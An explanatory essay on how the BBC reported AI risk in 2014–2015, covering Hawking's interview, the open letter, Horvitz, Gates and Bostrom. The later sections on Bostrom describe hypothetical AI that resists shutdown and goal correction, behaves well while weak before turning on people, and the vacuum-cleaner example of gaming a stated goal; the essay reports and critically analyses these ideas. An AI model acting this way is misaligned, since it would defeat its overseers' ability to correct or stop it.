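# BBC coverage of AI risk in 2014–2015: Hawking, the open letter, Horvitz, Gates and Bostrom

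## What did Stephen Hawking tell the BBC in December 2014, and what had come before?

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day end the human race. News organisations in several countries repeated the remark. Over the next ten months the BBC also reported on an open letter about AI research, a disagreement between Bill Gates and the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about machines far more intelligent than people.

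All AI in 2014 was narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as recognising speech or predicting the next word. Phones had voice assistants such as Siri, companies were testing driverless cars, and a computer had won the American quiz show Jeopardy! In June a chat program had passed one version of the Turing test, which required fooling 30 per cent of human judges into taking it for a person, according to City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking*. Robots still coped badly with noise, clutter and moving objects. Nobody had built what Hawking called full artificial intelligence, a machine that matches or surpasses humans in every area.

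In May 2014, Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the AI researcher among them and had co-written a textbook on the subject. The four drew on an idea now usually called the intelligence explosion, which they traced to Irving Good in 1965. The idea is that a machine able to improve its own design would also get better at improving it, and so would grow more capable at an accelerating rate.

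That summer Bostrom, who directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that most goals a sufficiently capable machine might have would lead it to destroy humanity. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August. On 24 October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Musk about AI. "If I were to guess at what our biggest existential threat is," he replied, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), "it's probably that." (An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) He also suggested national or international regulation.

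### Older warnings on the BBC

BBC audiences had heard versions of this warning long before. On 15 May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) gave a talk, *Can digital computers think?*, on the Third Programme, a BBC radio network. Most of the talk defends the view that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Towards the end Turing discussed why people disliked the idea. A machine that could think might think better than we do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the upper hand by switching off the power at the right moments, the species would "feel greatly humbled". Pigs or rats might in theory overtake us too, but not for millions of years. Machines could do it within a millennium, which was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Turing was more concerned here with humiliation than with death, and he did not predict extinction.

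The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was less guarded, forecasting in a BBC broadcast of 21 September 1964 that machines would "completely outthink their makers". NDTV quoted the broadcast when the clip resurfaced decades later.

The BBC News website had reported that AI might cause human extinction at least two years before Hawking's interview. In November 2012 the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* reported plans for a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, under a picture from the Terminator films. Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded the centre, described the danger as "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The following April, a reporter visited Bostrom's institute for the BBC's *How are humans going to become extinct?*, and the research fellow Daniel Dewey talked about an "intelligence explosion".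 Hawking's involvement seems to account for most of the difference in reception between his interview and these earlier reports.

### The interview

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. On 2 December he was in London for the launch of a new system that the chipmaker Intel had built for him. It kept his old speech synthesiser but reduced the work of producing text. To search the web, he had previously had to leave his communication window, move the mouse to the browser and then to the search bar, and type. Intel said the new software did all of that for him. The London company SwiftKey supplied a word predictor, which completes words as the user types and suggests the next one. According to Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*, the predictor also adapts to its user. The demonstration screen showed some of Hawking's most common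 words, including "cosmology", "horizon" and "pepper".

This was ordinary narrow AI, already on sale as a phone keyboard. It learned which words Hawking tended to use after which other words, though the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the main news story of the day, described it as learning "how the professor thinks".

The BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, explained in a follow-up article, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, that he had asked Hawking about AI because of SwiftKey's part in the system. The main story gave a slightly different impression, that Hawking had been asked about his upgraded equipment and had raised the threat from AI unprompted. According to Mark Bishop's *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, the question was how far engineers had come towards creating AI, which would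 mean that Hawking was asked about progress but chose to talk about the danger.

Hawking began his answer by saying that the "primitive forms" of AI that already existed had proved very useful. He continued, "But I think the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of ..." Once people had developed it, he said, it would "take off on its own", changing its own design faster and faster. People, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete and would be superseded". The Philippine news site Rappler printed this passage in full, and the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) has the same opening, including the words "But I think".

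The BBC's written story drops "But I think" from Hawking's famous sentence and starts the quotation at "The development", as if he had begun there. An update about four hours later left the quotation unchanged. The omission matters little, since "could" survives and the story paraphrases his praise for existing AI further down. Still, Hawking had offered an opinion and contrasted it with something he liked, while the BBC's readers saw only a free-standing pronouncement. The headline made a larger change by dropping the word "full", so that the threat appeared to come from artificial intelligence in general. The same article altered Musk's view more than Hawking's, turning his guess that AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat into a plain warning that it was.

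The interview covered more than AI. The short description on the BBC's video page, *Stephen Hawking: Full interview with Rory Cellan-Jones*, lists the new communication system and an adult website alongside the threat to humanity. Hawking said that the internet had sped up research but greatly reduced privacy. He cited the director of GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, who had called the internet a command centre for terrorists. He wanted internet companies to do more, but admitted that this would be difficult "without sacrificing freedom and privacy". He was also keeping his robotic voice. Its maker had designed it for a telephone directory service, and he now regarded it as his trademark. He had heard that children who needed a computer voice wanted one like his.

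Hawking had held this view since at least 2001. At the same launch he gave the Financial Times a nearly identical answer, down to the closing words about slow biological evolution. The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* has an extra passage comparing genetic engineering with the growth of computing power. Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, had published almost the same sentences as that passage in the Daily Telegraph, including the "real danger" that computers would "develop intelligence and take over". Hawking composed slowly and evidently reused text that he was happy with.

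### How the quotation travelled

The Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) reported the interview the same day, under a headline that also left out "full". But its text kept the condition that the technology would have to reach a level where it could surpass humans. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* used the BBC's shortened sentence and referred back to the article from May. Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* also opens with the shortened sentence.

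On 3 December, The Register's *Hawking* misquoted him. It changed "full" to "true" and his conditional "would" to "will", so that AI "will take off on its own" and humans "will be superseded", and it introduced the quote as a prediction that AI will spell humanity's doom. Three days later, Ingham and Mollard (2014) of the news agency AFP quoted Hawking correctly in *Artificial intelligence*, keeping his "But I think", and then asked other academics whether they agreed.

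### The argument, step by step

Hawking's answer to the BBC contains five claims, in this order.

1. *People will build full AI.* Hawking assumed this for the sake of the warning and gave the BBC no date and no method. In May he and his co-authors had written that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than human brains do. That makes full AI possible. It is no help with whether or when.
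2. *The machine will redesign itself.* He asserted this too. Matching a typical human is not enough for it, since typical humans cannot design computers. The machine would have to match its own engineers, and have access to its own workings and to hardware on which to run the new version.
3. *The redesign will get faster and faster.* The whole argument leans on this claim, and Hawking offered the BBC nothing in support of it. Each improvement has to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder, and it might not. To the Financial Times he cited Moore's law, in his version the rule that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He set this against the 18 years or so that people would wait to see the benefit of a genetic change. Twelve doublings fit into 18 years, a gain of about 4,000 times. But human engineers achieved those doublings, and a computer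 4,000 times as fast is not thereby 4,000 times as clever.
4. *Biological evolution is slow.* This is true and uncontroversial. It is less decisive than it sounds, because people mostly compete through tools and organisation. Hawking had allowed for that in 2001, when he called for direct connections between brains and computers so that machines would add to human intelligence.
5. *Humans will be unable to compete, and machines will supersede them.* Compete for what, he did not say.

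That last claim does not by itself imply "the end of the human race". Chess programs overtook the best human players years ago without harming them. To be lethal, a superior machine would need the means to do harm, and either a reason to do it or indifference to doing it. Hawking's answer to the BBC included none of these, so anyone who heard only the interview missed the argument's most important premise. It would be unfair to expect a full proof in a few sentences for television, and other people had supplied what was missing. Price had described machines whose interests don't include us, and Bostrom had made the case at book length. Even the Independent article went further than the interview. It described AI manipulating human leaders and developing weapons beyond our understanding, and raised the question of "whether it can be controlled at all".

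Some of AFP's interviewees went for these weak points. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist and philosopher in Paris, objected that Hawking had no evidence that a technology would develop separately from humans. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, came at it from the side of motive. Evolution had wired the drive to survive into people, he said, and that drive was key to AI but very hard to build into a machine. A machine without it has no obvious cause to compete with anyone. (Bostrom's answer, that almost any goal could be dangerous in a capable enough system, belongs to the later BBC coverage.)

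Most of the other doubters talked about timing. Tony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, expected no full AI in his lifetime. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford noted that researchers had been promising since 1956 that AI was 15 to 25 years away. These are good reasons not to panic in 2014, but they don't refute what Hawking told the BBC, which concerned the consequences of full AI rather than its arrival date. They apply more to his comments in the Financial Times, where he spoke of a real danger in the "not-too-distant future".

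### How the BBC balanced the story

The main BBC story said in its fourth paragraph that others were "less gloomy", and it cited Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, in disagreement. Carpenter believed that "we will remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time" and that it would solve many of the world's problems. He was an odd choice to oppose Hawking, because he expected full AI within a few decades, sooner than most of the academics AFP spoke to. He also accepted that a machine cleverer than us might help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us. He said we could not know which, but he was betting on the good outcome. Both men thought the bad outcome was possible, though they disagreed about how likely it was.

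A feature by Mark Ward on the same day included views from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University in California and the novelist Charles Stross. In his follow-up, Cellan-Jones put the question to two people with narrower concerns.

Ben Medlock, co-founder and chief technical officer of SwiftKey, whose product featured in the story, thought anyone working in AI should welcome what Hawking had said, and compared it with earlier debates about atomic power and nanotechnology. But he advised taking talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". He said the field had been over-optimistic since Turing, and that people "dramatically underestimate" the complexity of the human mind, which is shaped by its environment. Machines had managed single complex tasks such as translation, he said, but copying the brain was much further off.

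Alex Leveringhaus, a moral philosopher at Oxford, had just published a report on robotic weapons. He worried about removing humans from the act of killing, and described a weapon that could fly into an area, search for targets and attack without anyone pressing a button. He doubted that the dilemma was new, since artillery had raised a similar one. He too welcomed Hawking's intervention, because he thought society needed the debate.

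The two interviews moved the article away from Hawking's theory. By the end, Cellan-Jones was writing about driverless cars that might have to choose between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's, and he had set the theory aside as perhaps "a distant nightmare", though neither interviewee had tried to refute it.

### Was it Hawking's business?

Hawking worked on black holes and cosmology, and some of his critics thought he should have stuck to them. A writer in Skeptic magazine used the term "expert-creep" for scientists famous in one discipline making pronouncements on another, with the media's encouragement. The writer also complained that AI researchers already spent a good deal of time answering questions about the Terminator films, and that few of them had Hawking's celebrity to help them respond. Cellan-Jones recalled in the Archives of IT's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2021) that people who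 knew more about AI than Hawking did had found the warning "slightly hysterical".

Others at the time saw Hawking's fame as useful. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne who had been saying similar things for years, told AFP she was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out. David Dowe, in The Conversation, thought a warning from someone so prominent and credible deserved a quick response. His better argument was that Ray Solomonoff, one of the pioneers of AI, had written much the same in 1967. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but he thought "the dangers posed are very serious and the problems very difficult". He expected the breakthrough, when it came, to happen suddenly, within about a month, before anyone had practical experience of such machines. He wanted many people to start thinking about the problems before they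 arose.

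## How did the BBC report the open letter, Eric Horvitz and Bill Gates in January 2015?

At the start of January 2015, about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico to do roughly what Solomonoff had asked for. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young American non-profit that works on risks to human survival, hosted the meeting. Its president was Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors in The Independent. The meeting produced an open letter, which the BBC reported on 12 January. By the end of the month it had also reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft did not expect people to lose control of AI, and that Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, was worried about it. The headline on the letter was the least faithful to its source of the three.

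### The open letter

The conference organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, law, and how and when anyone might build human-level AI. Bostrom, Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, were the speakers at Sunday afternoon's session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Horvitz was on the scientific organising committee.

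FLI released the letter on 11 January, although its web page for the letter is now dated 28 October 2015. On the day of release, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Huw Price co-founded, reported over 70 signatories. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000, and the number eventually passed 11,000.

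The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. The signatories agreed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They thought the research might help end disease and poverty. They recommended "expanded research" on making AI systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

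Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) described that research in an attached document with the same title. Much of it concerns the near future. They wanted economists to work out which jobs machines would take first. They wanted lawyers to consider self-driving cars, whose makers, if they halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, might get 20,000 lawsuits in place of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also asked whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them. For computer scientists they listed four problems:

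- *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- *Validity* means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
- *Security* means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- *Control* means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

Of these, validity is closest to Hawking's subject. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Even if the proof is sound, the system can be harmful because the assumptions are false in the real world or somebody chose the wrong requirements. Russell and his co-authors gave an example that illustrates, on a small scale, Price's worry about machines that are not malicious. If a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its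 own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt, so the designer should have asked for a clean floor instead.

The document also has a section on machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. It argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such machines negligible, and that even a small chance justified a modest research budget, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. As a caution against confident denials, it cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance comparison seems fair for small sums, but it assumes that the research would provide some protection, and in 2015 nobody could be sure of that for machines that did not exist.

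### "Experts pledge to rein in AI research"

The BBC News headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong in both of its main claims. The signatories had made a recommendation rather than a pledge, and they had asked for more research without suggesting that anyone hold any back. The article's first sentence is milder, with the scientists "pledging to ensure artificial intelligence research benefits mankind", but it still wrongly describes a pledge.

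The rest of the article is better. It covers the hope of ending disease and poverty, the danger of mass unemployment, and the need for restraints on AI systems that control infrastructure, in case they break down. My best guess is that "rein in" came from this last point, and that restraints on machines were turned into restraints on researchers.

Hawking appears in the article's video caption and in its first and fourth sentences, and the last three paragraphs come entirely from his December interview. His argument about machines that redesign themselves is not in the letter, but a reader who reached the end would have taken it as the letter's. The BBC named only Hawking and Musk as signatories and otherwise said only that "AI experts" had signed. On FLI's list of prominent signatories, which has grown since, Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. The names above theirs include Russell, Horvitz,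 the three founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In December critics had complained that Hawking was no AI researcher. Five weeks later many of the world's best-known AI researchers signed a milder statement, which was arguably the bigger news.

The angriest response was Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called the BBC's headline a "falsehood". Judging by the letter's text, that charge is correct. The magazine also complained that the BBC and the technology site CNET had not quoted anyone who worked on the letter, which is true of the BBC. Selman told the magazine that the press always focused on AI taking over, which was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reach a goal in ways their designers never anticipated, such as mortgage software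 that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, said that the aim had been to show AI researchers as responsible people.

But the magazine also told its readers that journalists "are lying to you", and nothing in the BBC's article supports that. The article had a tolerable paraphrase of the letter under its headline, which a writer trying to deceive readers probably wouldn't have included. Popular Science also made the opposite mistake by treating superintelligence as a side issue that FLI had included for completeness. The conference spent an afternoon on the subject, and the research document has a section on it. When Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, the magazine added an update admitting that it had "underplayed" the institute's interest.

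FLI does not seem to have resented the coverage, since Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed both Popular Science and the BBC as sample coverage. Still, the impression the BBC gave was common. In the conclusion of the research document, Russell and colleagues answered people who had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

### Horvitz

Horvitz is third on FLI's list of signatories, after Russell and Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. On 28 January, BBC News' *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted his views with those of Hawking, Musk and the home-computer pioneer Sir Clive Sinclair. Sinclair had told the BBC that it would be very difficult for people to survive machines cleverer than themselves.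 "It's just an inevitability," he said. The article did not mention the open letter, which Horvitz, Hawking and Musk had all signed.

Horvitz's best-known words come from an online video marking his receipt of the AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize, and were not spoken to the BBC, as the article explains about halfway down. He said some people worried that humans would eventually lose control of certain kinds of AI, but "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

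The confusion is understandable, because the same page has a clip captioned "Microsoft's Eric Horvitz speaks to the BBC's Leo Kelion". The clip is probably from an older interview about building a natural-sounding virtual helper, BBC News' *Microsoft aims for AI assistant with personality*. That interview mentions reports that the technology might soon reach Windows phones. Microsoft announced its phone assistant on 2 April 2014, according to Chapman's (2014) *Microsoft launches 'Cortana', Siri-like smartphone assistant*, so Kelion must have spoken to Horvitz before then, months ahead of Hawking's warning. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft is trying to make AI more human, may influence Cortana*, Horvitz told the BBC that an assistant needed to know the context of a request, including the time of day and whether the user was driving or walking. He said it also had to match the rhythm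 of human conversation by working out a reply before the other person had finished speaking.

In the prize video, Horvitz said he was confident because he thought "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". His denial was therefore a prediction that people would take precautions and that the precautions would work, rather than a claim that none were needed. The BBC's headline fits either reading, though the article printed his reason in full. The BBC also printed his forecast that AI would be "the next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" for the big technology companies, but did not ask him the obvious question of whether companies in such a contest would have the patience to be proactive.

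The BBC reported in its first sentence that Horvitz thought AI systems "could achieve consciousness", but the article has no quotation to support this. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* went further and said he believed that machines *will* reach human-level consciousness. In his own writing from 2014, Horvitz treated machine consciousness as an open question for philosophers and scientists. A machine also wouldn't need to be conscious to escape human control. The BBC confused consciousness with loss of control when it attributed to Hawking a warning about "conscious machines". In December he had talked about full AI and said nothing about consciousness.

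According to the BBC, Horvitz acknowledged "one concern", privacy, because AI systems would be able to make deep inferences about people by "weaving together" scattered data. He thought AI could also supply the remedy. A service might tell its users that each had a one in 10,000 chance of ever having a query looked at, so they need worry about it no more than about lightning. This would limit what a company sees of its own customers, but it would not stop a stranger from drawing conclusions from their public posts. Horvitz himself had given tweets as an example of the data AI could combine.

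In *Minds and Machines*, the post he wrote for the prize, Horvitz raised concerns about privacy and then about machines that drive cars or control surgical robots. He wrote that these machines had to behave safely in unforeseen situations and resist hackers. He was optimistic, but said people would need to "remain vigilant". The BBC's headline also circulated in a shorter version, which Prowse (2015) tweeted that day as "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief". This version omitted "out of control" and so made a promise that Horvitz had not made. A badly designed car can kill people without any loss of control over intelligent machines in general.

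Horvitz ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, in Redmond, not the whole organisation. The BBC's article called him "a Microsoft Research chief" in its first sentence, which did not imply that he ran all of it, and mentioned the laboratory later. Other outlets overstated his position. ITPro called him "the chief of Microsoft Research", and City AM's *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* described him as Microsoft's head of research. Readers could then mistake his opinion for the company's.

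### What Horvitz wanted studied

Two days before the BBC's story, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published the essay *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which contained the line that journalists liked best: "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact." The next sentence begins with "However", and they went on to name three risks that needed more work: programming errors, cyberattacks, and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, their term for a machine carrying out an instruction too literally. For example, a car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 300 miles an hour and run over pedestrians. They also included fears of superintelligence in this third category. Their remedy was a machine that works out what people intend, checks itself for faults and stops to ask when it is unsure.

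They also wrote that people must not put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without "a high degree of assurance" that it will behave safely. This is a call for restraint in using AI, though not in researching it, and is firmer than anything in the open letter. If the BBC wanted an expert who favoured restraint, Horvitz was a better choice than the letter's signatories as a group.

A post on the forum LessWrong shows how easily readers could miss this. Its author quoted the essay only as far as "science fact". After a commenter protested that the quotation ended in the middle of a paragraph, the author added the missing text and changed the heading to *(misleading title removed)*. The author kept the underlying objection, and it is a good one. Dietterich and Horvitz were relying on machines with common sense and a reliable knowledge of their own failures, neither of which anyone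 could build in 2015. They also said little about why control might be harder when the machine is much cleverer than its makers. The author suspected that they did not believe in superintelligence.

Horvitz may not have believed that humans would lose control of AI, but he had already funded research into the possibility. In 2014 he founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which was to produce a report on AI's effects every five years. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed "loss of control of AI systems" among its topics and asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible and what research would make one less likely. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. Studies might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or else help to prevent them.

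Horvitz and Hawking disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI, but both had signed a letter asking for research on the question. Horvitz also thought that people were already dying because useful AI was slow to reach hospitals and cars, and that these delays would probably continue to matter more than the dangers. He listed the chance that public anxiety might slow or stop valuable research as a separate topic for the Stanford study.

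He held to this for the rest of the year. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* summarises a later article in which he and Dietterich again called for research on cybersecurity, programming errors, unintended behaviour and economic effects. The summary also counts fear itself as a risk. On 24 September Cellan-Jones chaired a discussion between Horvitz and the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal before an audience in Silicon Valley. According to the Computer History Museum's *MIT's Cynthia Breazeal and Microsoft Research's Eric Horvitz*, the discussion was to begin with their careers and projects, then turn to the possible perils of "superintelligence" and the good that machines could do. The BBC World Service broadcast the discussion several times in October under the title *Artificial Intelligence*.

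### Gates

On the day of the BBC's Horvitz story, Gates took questions from the public on Reddit. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) quotes the full question from a user called beastcoin, who asked "how much of an existential threat" machine superintelligence would be. The user also asked whether encrypting all internet activity might protect people by limiting what the machines know, but Gates did not answer that part.

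"I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates replied. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he thought, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

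Gates was giving a short answer to a question that assumed some threat, and he claimed less than Hawking did. He did not describe how the danger would arise or predict that anyone would die. He also gave no date for it, because his "few decades" start when a first stage ends, and he did not say when that would be.

The next day the BBC ran the headline "Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat" and reported that he had contradicted Horvitz. "Insists" suggests that Gates was defending his position in an argument, but he had not mentioned Horvitz and had taken the same position a week earlier, before the BBC published its Horvitz story. Another LessWrong post, *Bill Gates*, quotes an interview on Medium dated 21 January in which he separated job losses from the longer-term problem of strong AI whose goals conflict with ours. He called both "very worthy of study and time", but said he was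 "certainly not" among those who wanted to stop or slow things down. He placed himself nearer to Musk than to Google.

Other outlets sharpened the contrast. The Week's *Bill Gates* wrongly reported that Horvitz had denied that AI presented "any great risks". HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* invented an exchange for its headline, in which Microsoft says AI isn't a threat and Gates answers "Yes It Is".

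Gates took seriously a danger that Horvitz had regarded mostly as science fiction, and he was baffled by people who did not. But Horvitz expected precautions to succeed, while Gates had said only that there was something to be concerned about, and these views are compatible. Both men wanted the problem studied, and neither wanted AI research to slow down.

Popular Science thought Gates should have known better. To rebut him, it quoted LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI company Vicarious. The magazine found that they all thought superintelligence was not imminent. But Gates had also put the danger decades away. All four people it quoted are on FLI's list of signatories.

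## What did Nick Bostrom argue on the BBC, and who answered?

Hawking and Gates both warned about very intelligent machines without explaining why one would harm anybody. Nick Bostrom spends much of *Superintelligence* trying to explain why. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book "a dense meditation" and noted that it had nonetheless become a bestseller. Bostrom debated the subject on the BBC's Newsnight in October 2014, two months before Hawking's interview, and appeared for half an hour on HARDtalk in September 2015.

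### The argument

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He had worked out the core of his case before the book appeared. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two claims about the goals such a machine would have.

One is the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. People find this hard to imagine because every intelligent creature they know has evolved motives, such as hunger or concern for its young. A machine needn't have any of these, and Bostrom thought a simple, pointless goal would be easier to build in than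 human values.

Bostrom gave two replies to the objection that a really intelligent machine would realise that sand doesn't matter. The first was that knowing what is good may not be enough to make anyone want it, as David Hume thought. The second was that even if moral truths do motivate whoever fully understands them, a machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. I find this convincing, but it works partly because he defined intelligence so narrowly, and it shows only that such a machine is possible, not which goals engineers will give their machines.

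The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so a capable machine will probably pursue them. A machine whose goal is to count sand has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own existence, because it couldn't count afterwards. It also has a reason to resist correction, because it would stop counting if someone rewrote its goal. Greater intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would also help it count.

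Bostrom qualified this argument. A machine may gain little from gathering resources if it lacks the technology to use them easily, or if it has rivals of similar power, and he admitted that nobody fully understood what difference rivalry would make. The argument is strongest for a single machine that is far more powerful than everyone else. To that extent, it still depends on something like the runaway self-improvement Hawking described.

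If both claims hold, people are a problem for the machine, since they might interfere with it and they take up matter it could use. It might cooperate with them while that served its goal, but once it expected to do better without them, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". A weak machine's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, which is why Bostrom wanted people to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence.

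### Paperclips

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. Chen (2014) writes in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised it to counter the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a particularly clever human. Bostrom explained it in an interview on Oxford University Press's blog, which the Oxford Martin School republished as *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) eight days before Newsnight. In the example, a superintelligent machine wants as many paperclips as possible and is powerful enough to get its way. Without hating people, it might want to eliminate them because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. It might also want the atoms in their bodies to make into paperclips.

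Even a goal of making a fixed number of paperclips could lead a machine to keep acquiring resources. In a footnote to the 2012 article, Bostrom considered a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources to do so. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine has no other goal to pursue. The argument depends on an important condition, that the machine's goal gives it no reason to avoid using extra resources. A designer could try to build in such a reason. The example illustrates the danger of choosing goals carelessly, but it does not show that every goal is unsafe.

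In the blog interview, Bostrom also discussed Turing's idea of switching the machine off. He thought a superintelligent machine would expect people to try this and would take precautions. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had an off switch at the back of the neck. Apes, however, did not design us and never had the chance to test us first.

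Later critics tended to attack the idea that machines want things. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in The British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, said that they "don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do". But she added that a machine might solve a problem in a way that doesn't suit us, and the paperclip example depends on little more than that. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) described the book as closer to science fiction than to philosophical analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the 2012 article. Wilks also suggested that people might prefer machines with clear ethical rules to machines that calculate consequences. That is a better reply, because a machine that followed rules would not be maximising anything, though somebody would still have to write rules that covered every case.

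### Newsnight, 2 October 2014

Newsnight's item began with a film about DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis talked about a program that learned overnight to play Atari games better than people, and about Google's new ethics board. Laura Kuenssberg then interviewed Bostrom and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, for about seven and a half minutes. *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)* is Bryson's transcript of the whole discussion, which she made to see how she had done in her first appearance on a major news programme. She tidied it slightly but left in the interruptions and her own hesitations.

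Bryson and Bostrom came closest to a real argument when they discussed motives. Bryson asked who would build a machine with "the motivation to take actions that we wouldn't like". Bostrom could have given a good answer, that nobody has to do it deliberately because a harmless-looking goal can produce those motives by itself. Kuenssberg even turned to him and called the question the essence of the matter. He talked about general intelligence instead and never mentioned his paperclip example, so viewers heard him say that there was a danger but didn't hear why.

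Bryson returned to the point when Kuenssberg suggested that machines might start making decisions for themselves. "We would have to make that decision," she said, because people make the machines. Kuenssberg asked Bostrom who decides. He replied that nobody really does, and said, "I think that the drivers are irresistible." He said it might be better if the world could agree to slow down computer research, but he didn't think that would happen, and people would continue "towards the precipice".

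Bryson was talking about what a machine is for and how much it may do on its own, which its designers decide, while Bostrom was talking about whether to keep building more capable machines at all, which no single person decides. Both could be right, because a company that can't stop its rivals can still decide what to put in its own product, although competition may leave it less time to decide well. "Irresistible" was also a strong word for a forecast about politics. Bostrom had argued in the blog interview that the incentives were strong and that the work was spread across many fields and countries.

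Bryson and Bostrom disagreed about general intelligence partly because they used the term differently. For Bryson, its most basic form was associative learning, or matching an action to a situation, which animals already do. She said that deep learning, the method behind DeepMind's program, had succeeded by *restricting* how a machine learns. For Bostrom, general intelligence was the all-purpose learning ability that sets humans apart from other animals, and machines that exceeded us in it would be "a totally different game". Bryson's objection counts against the idea that AI lacks one special ingredient and will change abruptly when somebody finds it. It is a much weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, which requires only that machines might eventually surpass people at most things, by whatever route.

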